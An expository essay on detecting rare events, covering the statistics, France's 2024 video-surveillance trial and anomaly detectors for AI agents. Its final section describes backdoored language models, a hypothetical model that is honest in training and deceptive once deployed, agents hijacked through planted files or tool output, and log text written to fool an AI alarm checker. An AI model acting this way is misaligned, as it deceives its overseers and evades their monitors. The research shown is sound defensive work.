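The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the exact version to show that 2,995 error-free trials are needed to show that an error rate is below one in 1,000.

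If the crowd and the square had stayed much the same for a century, a hundred San Fermín openings without a death would show only that the risk is below about 3% per opening. Showing that a dangerous event occurs in fewer than one in a million one-minute windows would take three million windows without one, or nearly six years of footage from one camera. It would actually take far more, because neighbouring minutes are not independent, so it makes more sense to count days or festivals.

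The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in a million ordinary windows, an engineer needs to test it on three million independent ordinary windows without a false alarm.

A clean record may also do little to show which of two plausible risks is the true one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test in which an AI model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. This result is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000 as it is if the rate is one in 2,000, so it should hardly change anybody's mind about which is right. But if the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. Kaur therefore defends such tests for common harms but considers them inadequate for very rare ones.

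All of this assumes that somebody would have recognised the event. If only a detector with recall *r* can notice it, each observation has a probability *pr* of producing a recognised event, and the limit on *p* becomes 3/(*nr*). A recall of 10% makes the limit ten times as high, and if the recall is unknown, a record without detections sets no limit.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three concerns one kind of event. Good–Turing estimation asks how likely the next observation is to be of a kind nobody has seen before. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If *N*₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in *n* observations, the estimate is

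chance of a new kind ≈ *N*₁/*n*.

To see why, we can hide one of the *n* observations at random. Its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind appeared exactly once, which has probability *N*₁/*n*. The next observation has about the same chance of being a new kind. If a control room has logged 200 incidents and 12 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%.

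*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to decide when a developer has tested an AI system enough. A developer who checks an ordinary 95% limit after every trial, and stops as soon as it is low enough, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The paper's limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. In a test on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

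The method assumes that the test sessions resemble future use, or differ from it in a known way, and that the developer can recognise failures. An imperfect automatic judge is acceptable as long as every true failure has some chance of being properly checked. In one experiment, such a judge reduced the number of sessions needing a verified label to 896 but raised the total to 8,943.

Good–Turing methods do not weigh kinds of event by severity. The chance of any new failure could be below 10% while the chance of a disastrous one is one in a million. The methods also need many kinds of event. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), Alon Orlitsky describes using the formula to predict terrorist incidents across some 12,000 cities, with results that tracked the actual numbers well. He argues that this approach cannot give the probability of a single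 yes-or-no event, such as a nuclear war next year. Other participants objected that the formula ignores known similarities between cities and that the probabilities keep changing.

Extreme value theory, which Goix and colleagues use in their detector, can go further if the danger is a very large value of something measurable. It fits a curve to the largest values and extends it. Above a high level *u*, the chance of exceeding *u* by more than *y* is approximately

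P(*X* > *u* + *y*) ≈ P(*X* > *u*) · (1 + *γy*/*σ*)^(−1/*γ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *γ* the shape of the tail. When *γ* is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

Suppose the highest density in a square exceeded five people per square metre on 20 of 1,000 days, and that *σ* is 0.5. If *γ* is 0, the density will exceed eight about once in 20,000 days. If *γ* is 0.2, it will do so about once in 2,600 days, and if *γ* is −0.2, it can never exceed 7.5. Twenty days above the threshold of five are too few to tell which of these values of *γ* is right.

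The extrapolation also assumes that the same process produces both moderate and extreme values. That may not hold for crowds once density passes about six people per square metre and the flow drops. Even a correct forecast of density does not predict deaths, as the densest parts of the Pamplona crowd show. Researchers have applied similar extrapolations to rare behaviour in language models.

### Ranking is easier than knowing whether anything is there

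A detector can always produce a list of its ten most anomalous observations, even on a day when nothing happened. Deciding whether the day contained any real anomalies is a separate problem. Klüttermann and Müller (2025), in *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, studied it by comparing the anomaly scores of a clean dataset with those of a dataset that might contain anomalies. To have a 50% chance of noticing a difference, they needed about

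*N* = *α*/*ν*²

observations, where *ν* is the share of anomalies and *α* ranged from about 2 to 30 for the five detectors they tested.

The square arises because the anomalies add about *νN* high scores, while the number of high scores among ordinary observations varies by chance in proportion to √*N*. For the anomalies to stand out, *νN* has to exceed some multiple of √*N*, so *N* has to exceed some multiple of 1/*ν*². Even with *α* = 1, which is better than any detector tested, it takes a million observations for anomalies to stand out if they make up one in 1,000, and a trillion if they make up one in a million. AUROC can stay the same however rare the anomalies become.

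Klüttermann and Müller used artificial data with ten features. Their rule applies when the scores of normal and anomalous observations overlap. It doesn't apply to an anomaly so extreme that no ordinary observation could plausibly match it, such as a photograph of a collapsed bridge, where one example is enough.

### Filters, second checks and pooled alarms

The standard reply to the base-rate argument is that operators don't have to act on a single alarm. Suppose an operator passes each alarm through three filters, each with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the filters' errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the combined recall is 0.99³, or about 97%. About half the remaining alarms are real, even at a base rate of one in a million.

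The benefit of combining filters depends on how independent their errors are, and *R-BED* recommends using bounds that hold without assuming independence. If two filters each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary windows, the share that both flag could be anywhere from zero to 1%. At 1%, the second filter removes no false alarms. Two video detectors that both mistake a dense, cheerful crowd for a dangerous one would come close to this, while a video detector and a pressure sensor on a barrier should have fewer false alarms in common.

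Language models can now recheck alarms cheaply. In Canale's simulation, this cost less than one cent per alarm and reduced false alarms from about 33 a day to three. But the models also dismissed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the first stage had detected. Attackers could make this worse by writing innocent explanations into the logs, such as a claim that the engineering team had authorised a repair. Canale got better results by sending the most serious alarms directly to people and letting the model dismiss only the others. This still caught 61% of all attacks, with about six false alarms a day. The model missed none of the 25 attacks it was left to check, although it missed four in three new simulations.

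Other automated checks have a mixed record. *CORTEX* (2025) cites systems that learn from analysts' past decisions and substantially reduce the workload while missing few attacks. However, those decisions won't include an event that has never occurred. *CT0* (2026) tested a learned model that chose which quarter of the alarm groups analysts should read. It kept 6.0% of the groups linked to real attacks, far fewer than a random choice would have. Choosing the groups with the most alarms kept 42.4%.

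That simple method works because real attacks often set off several alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also proposes waiting for more signals before responding to a suspected hacker. For example, suppose a dangerous crowd lasts ten minutes, and a detector has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate per minute. If errors are independent and the operator acts only when the detector raises an alarm in at least five of the ten minutes, recall rises to 99% and the false-positive rate falls to about one in 40 million.

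But whatever causes a false alarm at noon will probably still cause one at 12:01, so real gains will be smaller. Waiting also leaves less time to act. Pooling over too long a period creates new false alarms, because unrelated signals add up. When Canale changed the time it took for a suspicious signal's weight to halve from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about ten a day to 120.

### When 10,000 false alarms are worth it

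Low precision is acceptable if responding to an alarm takes few resources and missing an event does serious harm. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) makes this argument for attacks that misuse a computer's own tools. Its detector raised far more false alarms than expected, but the paper still argues that having analysts sift through them is better than missing an attack.

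Responding to every alarm can be worthwhile even when almost all of them are false. Let *C* be the cost of a response and *B* the average loss it prevents when the danger is real. If the probability of danger is *P*, responding is worthwhile when *PB* > *C*, or *P* > *C*/*B*. Suppose that pausing the flow of people into a square costs €2,000, a crowd crush costs the equivalent of €100 million, and a pause has a 50% chance of preventing one. Then *B* is €50 million, and a pause is worthwhile if the danger is more likely than one in 25,000. In the first example, about one in 10,000 alarms is real, so the operator should respond to all of them. Over about two years, the pauses would cost €20 million and prevent an average loss of €49.5 million.

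The operator can turn this into a threshold for the detector. With *q*(*x*) as the density of dangerous observations and *p*(*x*) as that of ordinary ones, the rule is to raise an alarm when

*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) > ((1 − *π*)/*π*) · *C*/(*B* − *C*).

With these costs and a base rate of one in a million, the right-hand side is about 40, so an observation should raise an alarm if it is more than about 40 times as common in dangerous windows as in ordinary ones.

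Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score can lead to a very different decision from weighing the harm of each error, because F1 ignores how harmful misses and false alarms are. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the best threshold for F1 moved from about 0.55 to about 0.99 as events became rarer. Training can also weigh these errors wrongly. Canale gave a language model 1 point for dismissing a false alarm, −1 for dismissing an attack, 0.5 for passing an attack to an analyst and 0 for passing on a false alarm. With these rewards, dismissing an alarm earns more points on average whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. After this training, the model dismissed 43% to 86% of alarms for unfamiliar kinds of attack, compared with 36% before. Canale suspects that the rewards caused this but could not test it directly.

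The calculation also has to include how false alarms affect people. The detector in the example would interrupt the flow about 14 times a day. If tired stewards reacted so slowly that a pause prevented only a tenth of crushes, *B* would fall to €10 million and the pauses would cost about twice as much as they saved.

The base rate matters just as much. If it were one in ten million, the required ratio would rise to about 400. An alarm from this detector is only 99 times as likely in a dangerous window as in an ordinary one (99% divided by 1%), so responding to every alarm would no longer be worthwhile. An operator who has never recorded a crush can't determine the base rate from local footage and would have to estimate it from accidents at similar places.

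## What happened when detectors watched real crowds

In 2024, French police and transport companies ran detection software on live camera feeds at concerts, football matches and the Paris Olympics. Unlike a benchmark, the trial used continuous footage of real crowds, and someone had to decide what to do about each alarm.

The fullest account is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). This official evaluation committee included parliamentarians, lawyers, engineers and representatives of the software's users. Those users were the Paris police, the national railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. Together they connected about 800 cameras in some 70 places, at about 30 events. Dumont and de La Gontrie's *Rapport d'information* (2025), a review for the French Senate, puts the total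 cost at about €0.9 million.

A government decree listed the eight events that the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, entry into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, fires, crowd movements and excessive crowd density. The law banned facial recognition and left every decision to a person. Wintics supplied the software in the Paris region and Videtics supplied it in Cannes. They had trained it beforehand on short clips, some with an event and some without, and it did not keep learning from the cameras.

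The trial is more informative about how people choose thresholds and what they do with the alarms than about how well detectors catch disasters. The software could flag only what somebody had listed, so the trial did not test normality models. The government office that coordinated the Games reported no notable security incident during them, so there was no crush for a detector to catch or miss.

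### Thresholds that kept the screens quiet

For each camera, staff chose which events to look for and marked the part of the picture where those events mattered. For crowd density, they set a limit in people per zone or per square metre. They then ran the software without acting on its alarms and adjusted the settings. An interior ministry official had to supervise this work, which limited the time available. SNCF spent nearly two weeks on it before its first events, while Cannes had four days before its film festival.

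Small mistakes in the outline caused many false alarms. A camera flattens the scene, so the head and chest of a passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. The users had also adjusted their cameras in fine weather, and they had to switch some off for a while when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics.

The density limits were often high. A typical setting raised an alarm only when more than ten people were packed together at over five per square metre. The Pamplona crowd began to sway at an average of about four, so an alarm set at five could come rather late for an early warning (the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Pamplona figure is an average over a whole plaza). The Comité d'évaluation explains that users sometimes chose their settings to keep false alarms from disrupting work, and that the Cannes festival produced no density alarms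 because the limit was so high.

Crowd-movement detection produced even fewer alarms. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it got no alarms during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF recorded two, the Paris police recorded two during the Paralympics, and the Cannes festival had none. The software also tended to mistake people walking calmly in the same direction for a dangerous movement. The committee concluded that the results were too uncertain to judge. A high speed threshold would probably miss a slow, tightly packed crush.

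### Correct alarms and useful alarms

RATP checked its alarms during the Olympics and sorted them as follows. The percentages are shares of all alarms of each kind.

| Event | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that mattered operationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden zone | 1,222 (79%) | 324 | 11 (0.7%) |
| Abandoned object | 42 (22%) | 151 | 2 (1.0%) |
| Excessive density | 305 (88%) | 41 | 1 (0.3%) |

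Density detection did best on the usual measure, precision, at 88%, but only one of its 346 alarms mattered to the people running the network. For all three events together, 14 of 2,085 alarms mattered, or about one in 149.

The Comité d'évaluation explains this gap by separating two kinds of false positive. A technical false positive is a mistake about what the picture shows, such as a puddle flagged as a bag. An operational false positive matches the settings but interests nobody, such as an alarm about a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks. RATP's "correct" alarms include operational false positives.

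Whether an alarm counts as correct depends partly on rules that each user set for itself, and these can change the results a great deal. If a suitcase stands alone in the picture for a minute while its owner waits just out of view, the software has worked as configured, although nobody has abandoned anything. During the Olympics, SNCF had 270 alarms for abandoned objects, of which 168 were technical errors, mostly station furniture. Of the 102 correct ones, 81 were for cleaning equipment. Precision was therefore 38% if cleaning equipment counts as an abandoned object and 8% if it doesn't.

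Density alarms mattered so little mainly because staff were already there. Crowds become dense at exits and ticket barriers, where organisers post staff, and the committee thinks those staff would have reacted to a real problem without an alarm. A dense crowd is also often harmless, as in Pamplona. The 305 alarms may also count some crowds more than once, because RATP allowed a camera to repeat an alarm after 30 seconds. One crowd that lingered for ten minutes could account for about 20 of them.

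Intrusion alarms were more useful, probably because hardly anyone except staff has a harmless reason to be in a railway tunnel. Six of the seven interventions that SNCF credits to the software were for intrusions. In one, a person had got onto the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord and was willing to climb under a locomotive. The software alerted a video operator, who called station security, and the police later arrested the person. The alarm may well have prevented an accident, but this is one case, and nobody can know what would have happened without it.

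The Paris police, RATP and the committee count useful alarms differently. The police recorded 401 density detections during the Paralympics, with 42 false positives, and said that 55 of their detections of all kinds had led the control room to take some action. The committee credits the software with only one police intervention in the whole trial. RATP claims 62 "operational interventions" based on alarms. According to the committee, staff passed these 62 cases to the security control room, and only a few led anybody to intervene on the ground. A second look at a camera can be useful, as the committee points out, but it is much weaker evidence of prevented harm than a team that arrived in time.

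### Why nobody knows how much the software missed

To count misses, somebody has to watch the same footage without the software and compare the results. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for this check on at least a sample of the footage, but the users did it only occasionally.

SNCF searched its incident reports for listed events that had occurred in front of a suitable camera while the software was running, and found none. Without any known events to check, the search could not show whether the software would miss a real one. The reports also cover only what somebody noticed, so some events may have gone unrecorded.

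On 30 July 2024, during the Olympics, there were problems at the Gare de Lyon, one of the main stations in Paris. SNCF later checked whether its density detector should have raised an alarm. It concluded that none of the cameras set up for density could have detected any overcrowding, given what was in view. An engineer could fairly leave this case out when calculating the software's recall, but an operator also needs to know the recall of the whole system, counting every dangerous crowd on the site whether or not a camera could see it.

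The Paris police made no systematic check. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a water-sports venue outside Paris, the software flagged two police patrols that had entered a forbidden zone. Committee members asked whether it had missed any others. The police hadn't looked, but when they did, they found that only those two patrols had entered. Catching two out of two is a good result, but it shows only that recall is above 22%, with 95% confidence.

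The committee would have liked staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a closed area, which would have been an easy way to measure recall for such events. During a year-long trial at Willesden Green underground station in London, police showed weapons to the cameras outside opening hours, but they did so to train the software. Nobody can safely stage a crush, but volunteers could test whether a system counts the people in a dense group correctly.

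### The Cannes festival and afterwards

Cannes set its thresholds too low at first. During the film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or one every 30 seconds on average. One police officer per shift had to deal with them, day and night, and keep a log by hand. The officers handled 25,639 alarms, and none required sending anyone to the scene. Nobody handled the other 11,555, so some of them may have been important.

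The weapons detector raised alarms for people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying. The city concluded that the officers could have spent their time better elsewhere, and the officers found the system discouraging.

Results improved at later events, including a music awards show and the Christmas market. The city chose lower cameras, prepared for longer, worked more closely with the supplier and replaced the handwritten log. It also raised the alarm thresholds, so the drop in false alarms is weak evidence that the system improved. The weapons results are stronger evidence, because the detector recognised the rifles of patrolling soldiers, which it had missed in May, and a higher threshold alone would have made that less likely.

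At a marathon, the wrong-way detector had its directions reversed, and the supplier could not fix it before the race ended. In Cannes, only one alarm sent officers to a scene. It came from the Christmas market, where they found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

### What the users wanted, and what happened to the law

Dumont and de La Gontrie reported that all four users wanted to keep the technology or at least continue the trial. RATP's staff were enthusiastic, and in an SNCF survey five of six video operators favoured further trials. One of them said the false alarms didn't bother him because he could always see what had caused them. The Paris police were more divided, and one officer told the Comité d'évaluation that the software was "perhaps the future, not the present".

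These opinions deserve some weight because the people who answered the alarms know best whether the workload was bearable. SNCF has 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so even a mediocre detector could help by directing staff to the right screen. But staff can't tell from experience how many events the software missed, and those who hope to keep it have some reason to describe it favorably. Dumont and de La Gontrie judged the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial.

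The original authorisation ran until 31 March 2025. A bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed extending it by two years. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have removed the extension, but it failed. The upper house of parliament, the Sénat, adopted the bill's final text in February 2026 (*Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, 2026). Some members of the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, later sought to renew the trial until the end of 2030.

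A broader security law known as RIPOST followed in summer 2026. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against algorithmic video surveillance, lists the technology among the law's main measures in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) and reports that the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of the law. French lawmakers have continued with the technology although nobody has measured its recall.

### Alarms without enough people to answer them

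Even a correct alarm about something important is of little use if nobody can respond in time. SNCF therefore did not use the software in stations where, for example, the nearest guard would take several minutes to reach someone crossing the tracks. It also left out stations that already had plenty of police, such as those near the Stade de France. The software was most useful in stations with too few staff and police to watch everything but enough to respond.

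At Vaires-sur-Marne, police used the cameras to watch a large uninhabited area across the water from the venue. The area had no permanent patrol, but officers on bicycles could get there fairly quickly, and drones could check an alarm first. RATP also had teams available on its network, and the Comité d'évaluation says that RATP halved its response time, measured from the alarm.

The Kumbh Mela in India may show what happens when a detector sends alerts but there aren't enough people to respond. The Hindu festival drew tens of millions of pilgrims to the city of Prayagraj in early 2025, and the organisers used AI cameras to monitor crowd density. State officials initially announced that a crush near the river on 29 January had killed 30 people, but BBC reporters who traced victims' families later counted at least 82 deaths. An official who spoke anonymously said that the system had sent alerts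 but too few police were present to act on them.

If this is true, better detection would not have helped much. But the claim comes from one unnamed official, and it leaves out how often the system had sent similar alerts on nights when nothing went wrong. A detector that raises alarms throughout a crowded festival will also raise some before a disaster. The state government appointed a judicial commission to investigate the crush. To judge the official's claim, investigators would need the time and place of every alert, including those from safe nights, and a record of where the police were.

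### How a trial could show that alarms prevent harm

An alarm prevents harm only if several steps all succeed, so a trial should record the time and outcome of each one. Suppose that cameras can see 80% of dangerous crowds on a site, the software flags 90% of those, staff look at 69% of the alarms (the share handled at the Cannes festival), and help arrives in time in half of the remaining cases. About 25% of dangerous crowds would then get help in time. Perfect software would raise this to 28%, while increasing the share of timely responses from half to 90% would raise it to 45%. If the two improvements cost the same, the money would be much better spent on response.

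Even with these figures, we would not know what would have happened without the alarms. At the Olympics, for example, staff on the spot might have dealt with the same crowds anyway. A fairer trial would run the software on every camera but show staff its alarms only on randomly chosen evenings. On other evenings, staff would work as before and the software would store its alarms for later. Organisers might reasonably insist on always seeing alarms about extreme density, but then the trial could not measure the effect of those alarms. The trial should also take place where staffing is normal, unlike at the Games.

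A trial that measured deaths or serious injuries would have to be enormous. Suppose one dense crowd in 1,000 leads to a serious injury and alarms halve that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 dense crowds with alarms and as many without. The trial could be far smaller if it measured how long each crowd stays above a chosen density. If that time averages 12 minutes without alarms, with a standard deviation of 8, and alarms reduce it to 9 minutes, about 112 crowds in each group would be enough. The real number would be somewhat higher, because crowds on the same evening tend to be similar.

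A network the size of RATP's could probably collect that many in a season. But shortening crowding by three minutes helps only if those minutes were dangerous, so researchers would also need records of falls and fainting.

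## Anomaly detectors for the actions and internal states of AI agents

Trials of this kind would be much easier to run if the detector monitored an AI agent instead of a crowd. Developers can log every tool call, rerun a task hundreds of times and stage the dangerous event in an isolated copy of a network, whereas staging a real crowd crush would be unthinkable. A detector can also directly read a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network passes to the next.

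Agents are harder to monitor than crowds in other ways. All crowds obey the same physics, but an agent's ordinary behaviour changes whenever a developer replaces the underlying model or gives the agent a different task. Harmful steps can also look routine when viewed individually.

Researchers have tried all three approaches on AI agents: modeling ordinary tool use or activations, creating artificial examples of failure, and training detectors for one specific condition, such as deception.

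### Profiles of ordinary tool use

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a normality model from the order in which an agent calls its tools. It needs only the tools' inputs and outputs, so it also works when a company keeps the agent's prompts and reasoning confidential. One of their two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, asks which departments treat those symptoms and fetches a checklist from each one. TraceAegis works as follows:

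1. Use past traces to give each tool a level, depending on how early the agent calls it. Tools that the agent calls in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level.
2. Split each trace into short chains that move down through the levels. A patient with two departments to visit produces two chains.
3. Have a language model summarise each kind of chain as a rule, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
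4. Split each new trace in the same way. Raise an alarm if a chain has never occurred before, or if a language model judges that it breaks its rule.

The other test agent files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers collected 1,300 ordinary traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained new sequences of tool calls, caused by improper requests or malicious text in a tool's response. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose language model, and the table shows how many of the 150 traces in each half it caught alone and as part of TraceAegis.

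| Agent | Kind of abnormal trace | DeepSeek-V3 alone | With TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | New sequence | 120 | 141 |
| Hospital | Familiar sequence, wrong content | 113 | 148 |
| Purchasing | New sequence | 143 | 150 |
| Purchasing | Familiar sequence, wrong content | 84 | 130 |

The profile helped most when the sequence was familiar. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, caught only 13 of the 150 familiar-looking purchasing traces on its own, but 130 with TraceAegis. This is good evidence for normality models, because little in those traces looks wrong to someone who doesn't know how the agent usually works.

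The published scores imply that half of the test traces were abnormal and that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 ordinary hospital traces, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. The rate for the purchasing agent was about 7%. If only one hospital trace in 10,000 were abnormal, an operator would get about 346 false alarms for every correct one.

Both agents also follow a nearly fixed workflow, which makes "normal" unusually easy to learn. In a further test at a technology company, the agent searched software for security flaws and also followed a nearly fixed workflow. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 staged attacks that changed the order of this agent's steps. In one, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before running its checks. A general coding agent may never use the same sequence of tools twice, so a detector that treats every new sequence as abnormal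 would be useless for it.

TraceAegis is mainly a way to analyse completed traces, and the paper gives no figure for its delay. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, aimed for a detector fast enough to check a plan before the agent carries it out. It learned from 5,752 good plans, each paired with its task. One part of the network turns the task into a list of 128 numbers, and another reads the plan step by step, turns it into a list of the same length and then tries to rebuild the plan from that list. Training minimises

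max(0, *d*(task, own plan) − *d*(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error,

where *d* is the distance between two lists. The first term puts each task closer to its own plan than to plans for other tasks, so a sensible plan for the wrong task should stand out. The second has the same purpose as in any autoencoder, and should expose plans whose steps don't fit together.

Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good plans. For example, a telephone company's assistant would check roaming charges, upgrade a phone and then search for new apps to download. Trajectory Guard reached an F1 score of 0.92 on these plans, compared with 0.53 for isolation forest, which was given only the average of each plan's steps. Averaging hides a single bad step among several good ones. Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while language models used as judges took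 557 to 735 milliseconds through their providers' interfaces.

Trajectory Guard had recall of 86% and 92% on two outside collections of traces from failed or attacked agents. These results are limited evidence of transfer because neither collection contained normal traces, so a detector that flagged every trace in an unfamiliar format would have scored 100%. On the test with GPT-5's errors, precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of 5% or 6%. Advani chose the threshold using artificial failures, so the detector did depend on some examples. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of more than ten.

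### Unusual activity inside the model

An agent's log can look normal even when the model produced it in an abnormal way. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch this by checking whether the model produced an output for the usual reason. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on keeping AI systems under human control. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal information that its output leaves out.) Usually, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is going to replace the diamond with a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason.

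In ARC's formulation, *f*(*x*) is a number that describes the model's output for an input *x*, such as how safe the diamond will appear, and E[*f*] is its average over trusted examples. For a new input *x*\*, the detector estimates how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] the normal reasons explain. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection because the explanation can be normal or abnormal regardless of how unusual the input is.

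ARC hoped the method would also expose a model that answers honestly in training only because that helps it survive, then gives false answers once people rely on it. But whether the false answers count as having a new reason depends on how finely the reasons are described. Described coarsely, the model has followed the same strategy all along, so the method would raise no alarm. A finer description would also trigger alarms for harmless novelty, such as a guard stopping a new kind of thief in a new way. ARC also acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations for large models might be impossible.

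Experiments have therefore used simpler substitutes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer accurately when a question began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". The detector learned from the models' activations on Alice's questions and had to flag activations on Bob's questions. Early results were excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.95.

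The detectors may partly have been recognising the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each, kept most of the names for testing, and trained on easy questions but tested on hard ones. Their basic anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance,

√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

where *x* is the new list of activations, *μ* is the average for normal questions and Σ describes how the activations vary together. It measures how far *x* is from normal, in units of normal variation. The average AUROC was 0.816 for a model called Mistral 7B and 0.741 for the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic was easy for both. On questions about the populations of cities, the average across methods was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, no better than chance. Johnston and colleagues concluded that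 "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

More elaborate methods didn't solve the problem. Some estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, and others translated the activations into features that might be easier to interpret. Most methods based on activations made the same distinctions as the simple distance. Their success depended on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, compared with the overall variation. If the model represents two ways of working in nearly the same way, better statistics can't do much to separate them. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions as a group did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, but this requires collecting many cases first.

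EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work lower priority. Llama had learned the odd behaviour less strongly than Mistral, which partly explains why the detectors did worse on it. But Llama's behaviour was still clearly odd, and the detectors often missed it.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results from a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss (how badly it fits an answer) on trusted examples and on the new input. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose four changes give losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted example. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1 with that example,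 while one with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of zero and would look anomalous.

They tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. The hardest backdoor without deliberate concealment made the model reply with hostility whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. On this backdoor, the new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. The new method also scored at least 0.987 on simpler backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier methods had struggled on that model, but with a different kind of odd behaviour.

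The method needs more computation because each check runs the model repeatedly. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs for confirmation. The method also needs examples for which the developer trusts both the model's answers and its internal processing. Backdoors are also relatively easy to detect, because their creator has added a separate behaviour to an otherwise normal model. An agent that misuses its everyday skills may not have a separate mechanism to find.

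*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a related method for auditing a model before deployment. The method trains a second model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the second model learns everything except that behaviour. The anomaly score is the remaining difference between the two models.

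In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts and put those related to the trigger near the top. Its ranking score was 0.776, where 1 is perfect and a random order averages 0.181. Mild remarks about the books also raised the anomaly score, so an auditor could work out the topic without guessing the trigger. This works only if some prompts are close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, arguing that any large collection would contain them. An audit like this can help a developer decide where to look, but it does not raise an alarm while an agent is working.

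### Failures made to order

Supplying examples is easier for agents than for crowds, because a developer can rewrite a log without hurting anybody. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, started with 34,436 successful trajectories from tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated household work. They call their method "perturb-and-complete":

1. Choose a step, usually somewhere in the middle of the trajectory.
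2. Damage it in one of three ways. The agent makes a mistake in its reasoning or its use of a tool, repeats useless steps, or carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.
3. Have a language model write the rest of the trajectory so that it follows from the damaged step.
4. Label the result an anomaly and record the damaged step as the place where it went wrong.

This produced 31,742 anomalous trajectories, which the researchers paired with the originals. Human reviewers of 500 samples agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

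The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on these examples and compared it with models of similar size that had not been trained on them. F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous trajectories. A location counts as correct only if the model identifies the right step and roughly describes what is in it.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct location |
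|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.78% | 28.46% | 30.65% | 3.28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.64% | 64.66% | 64.20% | 9.07% |
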